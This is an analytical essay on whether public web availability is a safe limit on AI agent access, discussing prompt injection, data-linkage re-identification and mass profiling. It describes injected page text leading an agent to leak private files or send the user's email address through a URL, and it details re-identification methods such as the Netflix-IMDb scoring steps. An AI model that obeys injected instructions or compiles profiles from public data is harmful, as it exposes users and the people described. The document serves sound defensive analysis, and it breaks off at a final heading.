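# Is Public Availability a Safe Limit on What AI Agents May Access?

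## The assumption and what it takes for granted

Under the public-availability rule of thumb, an AI agent may access whatever anyone can already access anonymously. A newspaper's website, a searchable land register and a shop's price list count as safe to open to an agent under this rule. Email accounts, internal files and anything else behind a password need a separate decision.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, a browser or code. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add that an agent adapts along the way and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Someone who gives an agent a question does not choose the pages it reads and may never see a list of them, unlike someone who gives a chatbot a page to summarise.

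A furniture maker that wants a weekly note on its competitors' prices might set up a research agent that can visit any site on the open web but can't access the company's own order books, contracts or mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, includes a similar research assistant among its worked examples. The assistant can browse to any address, but it uses a sealed-off browser with no saved logins and has little private information beyond the user's request.

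### The case for the rule

The security case starts from prompt injection, in which an agent reads text placed in a page or file and mistakes it for instructions. Hidden text on a competitor's site might cause the furniture maker's agent to find the company's contracts and send them to a stranger. Developers have no dependable way to prevent this. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to read. He thinks developers may never fully fix the vulnerability.

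Limiting what an agent can access is more reliable than filtering what it reads, because the limit holds even when an attacker fools the model. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three requirements for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Without access to private data, a hijacked agent can leak only what the attacker could already get. Meta concludes that an injection against such an agent has "no meaningful impact".

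David C passes on a more general principle from a social media exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Web pages come from strangers, who can read the open web but none of the company's files, so an agent processing web pages should have the same access. This is close to an official statement of the public-availability rule, although the principle covers the agent's tools as well as what it may read.

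The rule is also easy to check. Anyone can open a page in a logged-out browser and see whether it loads, without having to judge how sensitive its contents are. Software can run a similar test. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard under which an agent automatically loads a web address only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent looks elsewhere or the user gets a warning. OpenAI found a list of trusted sites inadequate, partly because trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and strict lists raise so many false alarms that people learn to click through them.

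ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), a paper from a US think tank that favours open access to public data, points out that agents need public reference material to verify claims and check their own output. Tighter limits can make agents less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the person who proposed the privilege-dropping idea conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The furniture maker would lose little, since price research needs the web but not the contracts.

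Perhaps the best argument is that keeping an agent off a public page deprives honest users of help without protecting the page, because a malicious person can still open it in a browser.

### A claim about marginal risk

The assumption is a claim about marginal risk, the risk added by giving an agent access compared with giving it none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly for the release of AI models, as the increase beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a method for judging models that anyone can download. In one of its examples, a model that gives out biological information already on Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk. The public-availability rule applies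 the same reasoning to opening pages.

Let P be everything an anonymous stranger can read, and A everything the agent can read. The rule requires everything in A to be in P already (A ⊆ P). It follows that A ∪ P = P, meaning that the agent's access adds nothing to the total stock of readable material. But this implies that nothing more is at risk only if risk depends on that stock alone. Risk could also depend on how items combine, how much effort it takes to read them, who reads them and what they do next, and what reading them triggers.

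Kapoor and colleagues ask for considerably more than a comparison of what is readable. Their method has six steps:

- name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources
- establish the existing risk
- establish the existing defences
- look for evidence of added risk
- consider how easily defenders could respond
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

The public-availability rule bases its verdict almost entirely on the risk that already exists. Kapoor and colleagues also considered how much risk a new tool adds. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others, but they still judged the marginal risk of downloadable image models to be considerable, partly because the new tools were so much easier for non-experts to use.

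The choice of baseline also matters. Opening the web to agents might be a large change compared with a world without them, but one more agent adds almost nothing if a dozen rival products already browse. The makers of those products could each have argued the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns in a footnote of this slippery slope, in which people come to accept progressively more dangerous models because each differs little from those already available. A baseline without agents seems fairer for a rule about agents in general.

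### The four premises

To get from an unchanged stock of readable pages to unchanged risk, the argument needs four premises.

The assumption takes for granted that if each page is harmless on its own, the whole collection is harmless too. This is false if a stranger can combine a running club's results, a school newsletter and a photograph of a front door to work out when and where a particular child walks home alone. Combining information in this way is called aggregation, or the mosaic effect.

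The assumption takes for granted that effort does not hold attackers back, so any open page can be treated as one an attacker has already read. This fails when the effort of searching does deter people. For example, a county might post its eviction records online, one case to a page. No landlord would search forty years of them for former tenants by hand, but an agent could do it overnight for a few dollars. The protection a fact has because it takes effort to find, rather than because any rule forbids finding it, is called practical obscurity.

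*The agent adds no new actor or action.* The argument assumes that the attacker is competent and already at work, and that the agent only reads. The first assumption fails if a man with a grudge, who would have given up after ten minutes of searching, can get his former partner's new address by typing one sentence. Agents also do more than read. The research assistant in Meta's example fills in forms, and Meta lists help to attackers, spam and agents' mistakes among the dangers that its guide does not resolve.

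Treating public availability as a safe limit assumes that reading a page has no side effects, but a web request also sends information to the site. If an injected instruction makes the agent request a URL with the user's email address added to the end, the site's owner can read that email address in the server's logs. OpenAI built its URL check to prevent this kind of leak, and states that the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Even an agent with no access to files holds private information, because it has whatever the user typed when setting the task.

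NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a US government standard, separates confidentiality from integrity (nobody has improperly altered the information) and availability (people can get the information when they need it). In NIST's example, an organisation rates the potential impact of losing confidentiality as low for its public information, and that of losing integrity or availability as moderate. The public-availability rule covers only confidentiality, so an agent can follow it and still make a small site unavailable to other people by sending thousands of requests an hour.

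The general argument needs all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. Even then, public access may not be dangerous on balance, because a premise can fail only slightly or for only a few kinds of data, and an agent's usefulness may outweigh the added risk. We need evidence to determine how badly each premise fails, and where.

### What "public" can mean

The rule can also be read in several ways. Suppose a small clinic has a spreadsheet of its nurses' names, mobile numbers and night shifts. Whether an agent may open it depends on where the file is and on how strictly one reads "anyone can already access anonymously".

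| Where the spreadsheet is | Who can read it | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| On a page that search engines index | Anyone who searches for it | Yes |
| On a page with no login that no search engine lists | Anyone who clicks through the clinic's site | Yes, unless "public" means indexed |
| At a long address with no links to it | Anyone who guesses the address | Yes in principle, though perhaps no outsider has ever seen it |
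| In a data broker's catalogue | Anyone who pays | No if access must be anonymous, yes if being on sale is enough |
| In a stolen collection on a hackers' forum | Anyone who finds the forum | Yes, read literally |
| In an online folder the clinic forgot to lock | Anyone, until the clinic notices | Yes today, no once the clinic locks it |

Every row of the table describes the same file, and a stalker could use it in the same way in each case. Definitions of "public" already in use disagree. OpenAI's check treats a web address as public if an independent index has recorded it. ITIF treats a page as public if people can reach it without logging in, and describes US law as broadly doing the same. A page that visitors can reach only through a site's own search box could be public by ITIF's test but not by OpenAI's.

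The data broker row covers commercially available information, which is data that anyone may buy, such as location records. Payment usually leaves a trace of the buyer, so a strict reading of "anonymously" excludes such data, though the trace may not deter anyone.

Leaked data is a hard case for the rule's defenders. The argument from marginal risk applies in full, since attackers already have the file, yet most people would be reluctant to let a company's agent browse stolen staff records. That reluctance suggests that many who use the rule mean only material that somebody published on purpose. With the unlocked folder, timing matters, because the clinic can still undo its mistake unless an agent has already copied the contents into a report.

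Being able to read a page is also different from having permission. A site's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from pages that anyone can open, but compliance is voluntary. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), programs that harvest data in bulk often ignore the file, and its 1994 format cannot express detailed policies about how and when an agent may interact with a site.

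The rule does not give agents permission to access what ITIF calls "private-but-available" data, which is not on the open web but can be reached through a user's own accounts. In practice, one agent may have access to both public and private-but-available data, and can combine what it finds.

### Who could be harmed

The security argument covers one sort of victim, the owner of the secrets that a hijacked agent could leak. Keeping private files out of the agent's reach protects that person or company, but it does much less for everyone else.

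The people described in the data are the clearest example. The furniture maker's locked contracts don't protect a stranger whose personal details are spread over a dozen open pages. Investigators who use only sources open to anyone, a practice called open-source intelligence (OSINT), can link an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a real person, which is called deanonymization. That person may have willingly published every piece of information, each for its own audience. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the risk in terms of "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information carries the norms of the setting it came from: an agent working across settings can take a fact from one where it was appropriate and use it in one where it is not. For example, a nurse's name is appropriate on her clinic's staff page, but not alongside her home address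 and night shifts in a file that somebody requested about her.

An agent can also expose its user, through its actions as well as what it writes. *SPILLage* (2026) draws attention to oversharing through behaviour, which earlier work on web agents had overlooked. An agent that filters a shop's listings for maternity wear reveals something about its user without typing anything. The exposure grows when the agent can read the user's accounts. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy and security?* contrasts an agent that researches public data with one connected to a calendar and email, and urges people to ask in both cases what happens to their own data, their family's and their employer's.

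Contact with the open web creates risk for the organisation running the agent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, thinks organisations may need to filter and monitor agents exposed to the internet more than those that work only internally. Webb also said that logs of an agent's decisions could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company whose agent compiled a profile of someone from public pages might then have to explain the profile.

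Website owners pay for the traffic that agents generate, and agents may disregard the conditions those owners set. Agents can also harm people who neither use them nor appear in the pages they read, such as people who receive their spam or are mistaken for somebody else. For example, a man can lose a tenancy because an agent read an accurate public page about a convicted fraudster with the same name and took it to be about him.

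## Theory: how harmless public facts combine into sensitive ones

Date of birth, sex and ZIP code are mundane facts that people readily write on forms, but together they uniquely identify most residents of the United States. This is a problem for the first premise, that harm lies in single items, and fairly simple arithmetic shows how large the problem is.

### Counting bits

Bits measure how much a fact narrows down who someone is. Each bit halves the number of people a description could fit. A fact true of a share p of the population carries −log₂(p) bits, according to a primer on online identification by EFF, a US digital rights group. About one person in 365 was born on 2 January, so knowing that someone has that birthday provides log₂(365), or about 8.5, bits.

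The U.S. population was 341.8 million in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Since log₂(341,800,000) is about 28.3, someone who has no idea which US resident a record describes needs about 28 bits of information to identify that person. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, the mathematician John Cook adds up the bits that the three ordinary facts supply.

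| Fact | Bits |
|---|---|
| Day and month of birth | 8.5 |
| Age in years | 6.4 |
| Sex | 1.0 |
| Five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode) | 13.8 |
| Total | 29.7 |

The total is 29.7 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to single out one person among 341.8 million. It corresponds to about 870 million equally likely combinations (2^29.7), or an average of about 0.39 people per combination (341.8 million ÷ 870 million). Most combinations match nobody, and those that match anyone usually match only one person.

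It is hard to single out one of these facts as the sensitive one. The birthday matters, because without it about 140 people share each combination of age, sex and postcode, but on its own it fits more than 900,000 Americans. A full birth date and sex, without a postcode, still fit more than 5,000 people. A reviewer who looked at the facts separately would have no reason to hold back any of them.

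### Why the simple sum is too high

Twenty-eight bits would be enough to identify everyone if each person were assigned a different combination. But birthdays fall at random, so some people share a combination while other combinations go unused. When people are distributed at random among as many combinations as there are people, only about 37% of them (1/e) have a unique combination. At 0.39 people per combination, about 68% do. Giving 99% of the US population a unique combination would take about 35 bits.

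Even 68% is too high, because people are not spread evenly across ZIP codes. Cook (2018), in *Bits of information in a US zip code*, calculates that a ZIP code would carry 15.4 bits if all 43,000 or so had equal populations, but that it carries 13.8 on average. The table already uses the lower number, but individual ZIP codes vary widely. In EFF's 2007 figures, one Beverly Hills ZIP code had 21,733 residents and one in Louisville, Kentucky, had 452, so the Louisville code carries 5.6 bits more. The facts known about someone in the Louisville code may carry more bits than are needed to identify them, but the excess does not help identify someone in Beverly Hills, who may still be indistinguishable from several others.

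The sum also assumes that the facts are independent. In EFF's example, a star sign is worth 3.6 bits alone but adds nothing for an attacker who already knows the birthday. If the attacker knows only that the person was born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits. Age and ZIP code also overlap, since students live near universities and soldiers on bases. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, advises a man who wants to be anonymous to claim that he is 21 and lives at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, where he would share his sex, age and ZIP code with 4,099 others. An attacker who also knew his exact birthday would still have about 11 candidates.

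These corrections can be large. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, compared a model that uses only the average number of bits with one that also uses the shape of the distribution. Over 400 datasets, the bits-only model's typical error was nearly 11 times as large. The usual rule of thumb is that 33 bits can identify anyone on Earth, but they calculate that an average of 40 bits could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how unevenly people are distributed.

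The best-known estimate of how many Americans can be singled out by birth date, sex and ZIP code is higher than the evidence supports. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated from the 1990 census that these three facts probably made 87% of Americans unique. Golle repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He took the number n of people of the same sex and age in a ZIP code, assumed that their birthdays were spread evenly through the year, and computed how many would share a birthday with no one else in the group as n × (364/365)^(n−1). In a ZIP code with 100 women aged 40, about 76 of them would be unique.

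Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that it was related to how the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. She divided each ZIP code into age bands and counted everyone in a band as likely to be unique if the band had no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380 combinations (365 days × 2 sexes × 6 years). A band of exactly 4,380 people would therefore count as entirely unique, although by chance only about 37% of them would have a combination that no one else in the band shared. For bands just over the limit, the rule errs in the other direction by counting nobody as unique.

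The science writer Brian Hayes (2014) also gets 87%, by a different method. He assumes that every ZIP code has 5,000 men and that 36,500 birth dates are equally likely, so 4,360 of the men have a birth date that no other man in their ZIP code shares. He calls this a crude approximation, and the difference between his answer and Golle's is a fair measure of the error introduced by assuming an even distribution.

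Golle also shows how quickly the risk changes with the detail of the birth date. The table gives the share of the population in 2000 whose combination of sex, location and birth information was unique.

| Location known | Year of birth | Year and month | Full date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 0.2% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| County | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.8% |

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. County, sex and full birth date placed 43.6% of the population in groups of five or fewer. So the lower estimate doesn't make the premise sound. It matters more for judging how often an attack would succeed.

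### Linking two files

To name a person whose combination of facts is unique, an attacker needs a second file that has the same facts with names attached. Sweeney uses the term quasi-identifier for a set of facts that includes no name or address but, in combination, matches one person or very few. Anyone who has two files that share a quasi-identifier can join them.

Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital data that US states collected, and often gave to researchers and companies, left out names but included ZIP code, birth date and sex alongside diagnoses and treatments. In 1997 she linked the two kinds of data and found the hospital records of William Weld, who had been governor of the state. According to Hayes, Weld confirmed that the records were his.

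Outsiders could get each file, at least if they paid or asked, but could not learn the governor's diagnosis from either one alone. The case helped to shape the privacy rules for US health data. Fifteen years later, the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones re-examined it in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). His main criticism is that a voter roll does not list everyone. By his figures, reported in Techdirt's *Protected To Death* (2012), Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents but only about 54,000 registered voters. Sweeney could see that only one man on the roll matched the record, but not whether an unregistered man matched it too.

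Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so there were 365,000 possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date over a hundred years. If the 46,000 or so unregistered residents were spread evenly over them, the chance that at least one shared any given combination would be roughly 12%. The match based on the voter roll was therefore likely, but not certain until Weld confirmed it.

Sweeney and two colleagues later tested the method on people whose names could be checked. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project post their genetic data publicly, and 579 of them had included their sex, ZIP code and birth date. Hayes reports that the team matched each of 130 files to a single entry in a voter list, and the project's administrators confirmed at least 121 of the names. That is a precision (the share of guesses that are right) of 93% and a recall (the share of all targets correctly identified) of 21%.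 Incomplete lists do protect many people, as Barth-Jones argues, but they did little for the people the method matched. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* presents a statistical model that estimates how likely a particular match is to be correct. An attacker can sometimes use it to be confident about one person's match even when few people in the population are unique.

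Data holders can counter linkage by blurring the quasi-identifier. Under one standard in US health privacy rules, they give only the first three digits of most ZIP codes. Cook calculates that this cuts the information in a ZIP code from 13.8 bits to 9.2. Blurring works if the data holder knows beforehand which fields an attacker will have.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that nobody can know this for many kinds of data. Netflix had published 500,000 subscribers' film ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched some of these records to named or traceable accounts on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films in public.

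Suppose an attacker knows roughly how a colleague rated six films, and roughly when. The method has three steps:

1. For every record in the dataset, a program adds up points for each film on which the record is close to what the attacker knows.
2. Rare films earn more points. The weight of a film is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
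3. The program compares the best score with the runner-up. If the gap is large for the spread of scores, it reports a match, and otherwise it reports none.

Rarely rated films get more weight because they reveal more about who rated them. Singling out one of 500,000 records takes about 19 bits of information. Knowing that someone rated a film that half of all subscribers rated provides one bit, while a film that only 500 people rated provides about ten, so two films that rare would nearly be enough if tastes were independent. Because the method adds up partial matches, a wrong date lowers a record's score without ruling it out.

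Narayanan and Shmatikov needed between two and eight movie ratings to identify a person's record in the data Netflix had released, even when the dates were up to two weeks off and some of the ratings were wrong. This worked because the vast majority of records had no similar record in the dataset. When they tested the method on around fifty IMDb users, they found two matches, but Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so most of the fifty probably had no record to find. The matched records showed apparent political preferences that the subscribers had not put on IMDb. Researchers have since given AI agents the same task.

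Hundreds of people may share a film rating, so it is not a quasi-identifier in Sweeney's sense. But it becomes part of one for a particular subscriber when an attacker happens to know it. No fixed list can therefore cover every dangerous field, so keeping agents away from a few kinds of fact would not repair the first premise.

### Inference and aggregation

Database security specialists have worked on this difficulty since well before the web, and divide it into two problems. One is the inference problem, in which a user works out forbidden information from permitted information. Suppose a company lets staff look up anyone's grade and publishes the salary for each grade, but treats individual salaries as confidential. Any employee can then work out anyone's salary from two permitted look-ups.

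The aggregation problem is that a collection can be more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is the staff directory of a secret agency. A caller can get one person's extension from the switchboard, because a single name, department and number are harmless together. The complete directory is secret because it shows how many people the agency employs and how many work in each department, and comparing two editions shows which departments are growing. There may be no particular entry at which the collection turns from harmless to secret. Aggregation overlaps with inference, since a reader with the whole directory can infer the size of a department, but the agency can decide to keep the directory secret without having any specific deduction in mind.

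An item-by-item permission check catches neither, because it approves or denies each record separately. If it approves access to both the grade and the salary scale, it has released the salary. It can prevent this only by denying one of the two to everybody, including people with a good reason to see it. For the directory, it would have to deny nearly every entry, and the switchboard could not function.

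Checking every combination in advance is also impractical, because a thousand pages contain about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. A check that records what each reader has already seen can do better, and researchers have tested such checks as one safeguard. But the record does not cover what a reader learnt elsewhere, or two readers who each take half the directory.

The public-availability rule is an item-by-item check of this kind. The logged-out browser test gives the same result for a page regardless of what the agent has already read.

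A defender of the rule can reply that attackers can read the same pages and make the same combinations. Let P again be everything an anonymous stranger can read, and let D(P) be everything someone could derive from it. If attackers already have all of D(P), an agent that combines pages adds nothing, and the rule no longer needs its first premise. This seems to be the best remaining version of the rule, but it assumes much more about attackers. Anyone with a web browser has P, but attackers have D(P) only if someone has already found the right pages, matched them and removed the false matches for every possible target. The defence therefore depends on the second premise, that effort does not hold attackers back.

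### The mosaic idea and its critics

Intelligence agencies have long assumed that their opponents combine minor facts to uncover secrets. For example, an analyst collects train timetables, promotions and equipment orders, none of them revealing on its own, and works out where a new unit is located. US courts took up the idea in the 1970s in cases about what the government had to disclose, and in 1978 a federal appeals court in Washington compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic.

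The idea is also part of the US rules on official secrets. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. They may do so if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship, and if that relationship passes two tests:

- it meets the order's ordinary standards for classification, which include that an official can identify or describe the damage disclosure would do
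- the individual items do not otherwise reveal it

The agency's directory would qualify for classification if the size of a particular department were itself a proper secret. An agency can't classify a collection of unclassified documents just because of its size. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it lets an agency classify its own compilation but does not bind an outsider who gathers the same information from newspapers.

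The legal scholar David Pozen made the main case against mosaic claims in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He studied how US agencies used them to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and found that they did so more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. He accepts that the idea is essentially valid, but objects that an agency can apply it in a way nobody can refute. Any fact might complete some sensitive picture, the agency can refuse to describe that picture because doing so would reveal it, and a judge cannot know which facts an enemy already has. Such claims are open to abuse, and Pozen argues that judges should stop deferring to them.

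His objection also applies to AI agents. Anyone who wants to keep agents off a website, perhaps for commercial reasons, can say that its pages might combine with others into something harmful, and no operator can prove that they never will. If that possibility were enough to justify a restriction, it would justify restricting the whole web.

The remedy is to ask for a falsifiable claim that states which items combine, what they reveal and what else the attacker has to know. Someone who has not seen the sensitive fact can then try to derive it, once with the disputed item and once without. If the success rate is the same both times, the item adds nothing. The tester also has to count wrong answers, because a method that produces a confident story about everybody does not show that the items reveal anything. For an official secret, people with security clearance could run the test in private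 and give a judge the result.

The Personal Genome Project study largely meets this standard, since the team named 130 people and the administrators could say which names were right. Such a test can also support disclosure. According to Golle's figures, sex, ZIP code and year of birth together single out only 0.2% of people, so an objection to publishing a register that gives those facts would need further evidence.

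### When a combination is wrong

Measuring what a reader could infer does not show whether the inference would harm anyone. An employer who checks an applicant's CV against a public register of qualified nurses links two files by a quasi-identifier, and hardly anyone objects. Counting the bits of information revealed will not distinguish that employer from someone who looks up a governor's diagnosis.

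Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity might help explain when combining public facts violates privacy. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory describes a flow of information by the people involved, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of its setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and the hospital may share the record with researchers after removing the patient's name. If someone restores the name and the diagnosis reaches a stranger, both the recipient and the terms have changed. An employer who checks a nurse's entry in a nursing register to see whether she is qualified is using the register for its intended purpose.

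On this view, a fact's norms still apply when it is public, so the theory rejects the premise of the public-availability rule. The theory also covers people whose names were never hidden. Daniel Solove's 2006 classification of privacy harms, as summarised in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024), lists aggregation separately from identification. Someone who gathers everything about a named neighbour from a dozen sources may do harm without identifying anyone.

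The theory is harder to use as a rule for software. Norms are often vague or disputed, and few people have settled expectations about a program that reads every page about a town overnight. KC and colleagues note that a system that followed contextual integrity would have to record the setting in which someone gave a piece of information, judge whether a later use suited that setting, and block transfers that had no independent justification. Their main concern is a chatbot's memory, which its operator controls, whereas web pages rarely come with a statement of the norms they were published under.

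KC and colleagues also propose a definition for harm that arises only from a chain of steps. They call it compositional privacy harm, and it has three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful in itself.
2. Each step is necessary, so that without it the information would not have reached the point where it did harm.
3. The chain as a whole carries information out of its original setting against that setting's norms (or against a legal rule that protects it), with a real effect on the person.

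They distinguish compositional risk from cumulative risk, where each step is visibly a little unsafe. In a compositional case, a reviewer would be right to find nothing wrong with any single step.

In their example, a cancer survivor lives in a country where the law lets people keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the illness will return. Later, the same chatbot helps them fill in an insurance form. It drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software raises the risk rating. The legal protection has failed, even though the chatbot company and the insurer exchanged information only through the survivor.

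The first condition, that each step be lawful, is awkward even here. KC and colleagues concede that the second step might breach the rule that a company may use data only for the purpose it collected them for, and that the insurer's step might breach the law that protects survivors. They answer that a reviewer would still have to reconstruct the whole chain to notice. That is fair, but it only shows that a breach would be hard to detect, which doesn't make the step lawful. If a court ruled one step illegal, the case would fall outside the definition, even though what happened to the survivor would be the same. The condition should probably require instead that each step look acceptable to someone who reviews only that step.

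The second condition, that each step be necessary, causes more trouble on the open web, where the same fact tends to appear in several places. If two pages both give a woman's street, an agent that reads both has taken two steps, and neither was necessary. The same problem arises in the Netflix attack whenever an attacker knows eight ratings and any six would have been enough. Read strictly, the condition excludes the cases with the most public information. A looser version avoids this by requiring only that each step belong to some set of steps that would be enough together, but not if any one were removed.

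The third condition works well when the information was first shared in confidence, as in the cancer example. It is less clear which norms apply to a running club's results, which the club posted for anyone to read. The definition also requires a real effect, so it applies only after somebody has suffered one. It can help an investigator, but an agent cannot use it to decide whether to open the next page.

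The Weld case is the most famous example of harm by combination, so any definition of that harm ought to cover it. As far as anyone has shown, it was lawful to supply the hospital data, to sell the voter roll and to compare the two. But the case fails one of the conditions, because the voter roll was not necessary: a governor's date of birth is in reference books, and a local reporter could have supplied his ZIP code. It may also fail a second, because the link had no obvious effect on Weld beyond a stranger's knowing about his health, which may not count as a real effect.

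KC and colleagues consider cases hard when no single company ever has all the pieces of information. This is less of an obstacle with research agents, because an agent that copies facts from a dozen pages into one report has gathered the pieces itself, and its operator can read the report before anybody uses it.

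## Theory: cost as a protection, and what scale and persistence change

The claim that attackers have already combined whatever is public depends on the second premise, that effort does not hold them back. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, that cost has always protected privacy online, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

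### Who is worth investigating

Suppose information about a particular person is worth v dollars to whoever wants it most, and searching for it costs c dollars, including the searcher's time. If the search succeeds with probability p, the searcher goes ahead if p × v is greater than c.

The table applies this model to an imaginary city of a million people, with an invented spread of values. A professional investigator costs about $300 per person and an agent about $16, a ratio close to the eighteenfold saving that Paleka and colleagues measured.

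| Value of the information to whoever wants it most | People (invented) | Worth investigating at $300? | Worth investigating at $16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $3,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| $300 to $3,000 | 9,500 | Yes | Yes |
| $32 to $300 | 110,000 | No | Yes |
| $16 to $32 | 80,000 | No | Yes |
| Less than $16 | 800,000 | No | No |
| Total worth investigating | | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Agents make twenty times as many people worth investigating, for almost the same total cost. Professional investigations of 10,000 people cost $3 million, while agents can investigate 200,000 for $3.2 million. The first 10,000 might include company directors and spouses in an expensive divorce. The other 190,000 are more ordinary people, such as a prospective tenant, a first date, a rival for a promotion or someone who won an argument on a local forum.

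The second premise is roughly right about the first 10,000, because somebody would have paid to investigate them anyway, but it is wrong about the other 190,000.

It seems safe to predict that cheaper searches will expose more people, but how many more in a real city depends on how many people are worth between $16 and $300 to someone, and there is no good measurement of that. If the number of people worth more than v dollars is proportional to 1/vᵃ, cutting the cost from $300 to $16 multiplies the number of targets by (300 ÷ 16)ᵃ, which is about 4 if a is 0.5 and about 81 if a is 1.5.

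If the professional always succeeded and the agent succeeded half the time, a target would have to be worth more than $32 to justify using the agent, and 120,000 people would meet that threshold rather than 200,000. The smaller number is less reassuring if some failures are false matches, which can harm people whom nobody meant to investigate.

When investigations are cheap enough, a large organisation can investigate a whole population instead of choosing targets. Investigating the whole city would cost $300 million with professionals and $16 million with agents. The organisation could then look for everyone who fits a description, such as everyone who attended a particular protest, even if each person was worth little to it. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that powerful AI can assemble "scattered,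 individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. He was mainly worried about governments, which can buy much of the data.

### Cost as an unwritten protection

Practical obscurity comes in degrees. An old eviction record may be obscure to a landlord with an hour to spare but not to a firm with a team of clerks.

Language models make it cheaper to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the models do not necessarily exceed human ability at this task, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. A safety test that checked only whether an agent can find something a person could not would therefore miss the drop in cost.

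The US Supreme Court had used the idea of practical obscurity by 1989, but *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) explains more fully why people overlook this kind of protection. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Surden lists four things that restrain behaviour by making it more costly: laws, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which he calls structure. People build some structural barriers on purpose, such as fences and encryption. Others result from the limits of technology at the time, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For example, society does not need a law against seeing inside a closed bag from a distance while nobody can do it.

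Surden's main example is court records. A single case can produce thousands of pages, and some contain social security numbers or financial details. When the files were on paper, a searcher had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them. This was too laborious for anyone to do often or at random. Searchable copies on public websites then removed most of the labour. Surden compares such a change to repealing a privacy law, except that no legislature decided on it.

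The lack of a law against reading something therefore doesn't show that society chose to leave it unprotected. Lawmakers may have seen no need for a law because the information was already protected by being hard to search. This is a serious objection to treating public availability as a sign that exposure is acceptable, since the official who opened a set of files may have pictured one visitor at a time asking for one file.

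Surden thinks structural barriers can protect people better than laws, because laws only deter. Surden cites the economist Gary Becker, who argues that people break a law when the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction. A structural barrier prevents the conduct and needs no police, but it can disappear suddenly when a new technology removes the effort or expense involved. Searching public pages usually carries no legal penalty, so once searching is easy, there may be little else to discourage it.

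He describes these barriers as close to all-or-nothing. That description fits a computer system that refuses a command better than it fits the cost of a search. In the imaginary city, some people were unprotected even when a search cost $300, and 800,000 people are still protected when it costs $16.

Structural barriers also hinder legitimate uses along with harmful ones. The labour of searching paper files obstructed historians, tenants checking up on a landlord, and identity thieves alike. Surden therefore recommends that when a barrier disappears, lawmakers identify the harmful conduct and restrict it with a narrower rule, so that people keep the benefits of easier searching. His argument supports limiting what people may do with agents more than it supports keeping agents off public pages altogether.

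### What it cost to follow a car

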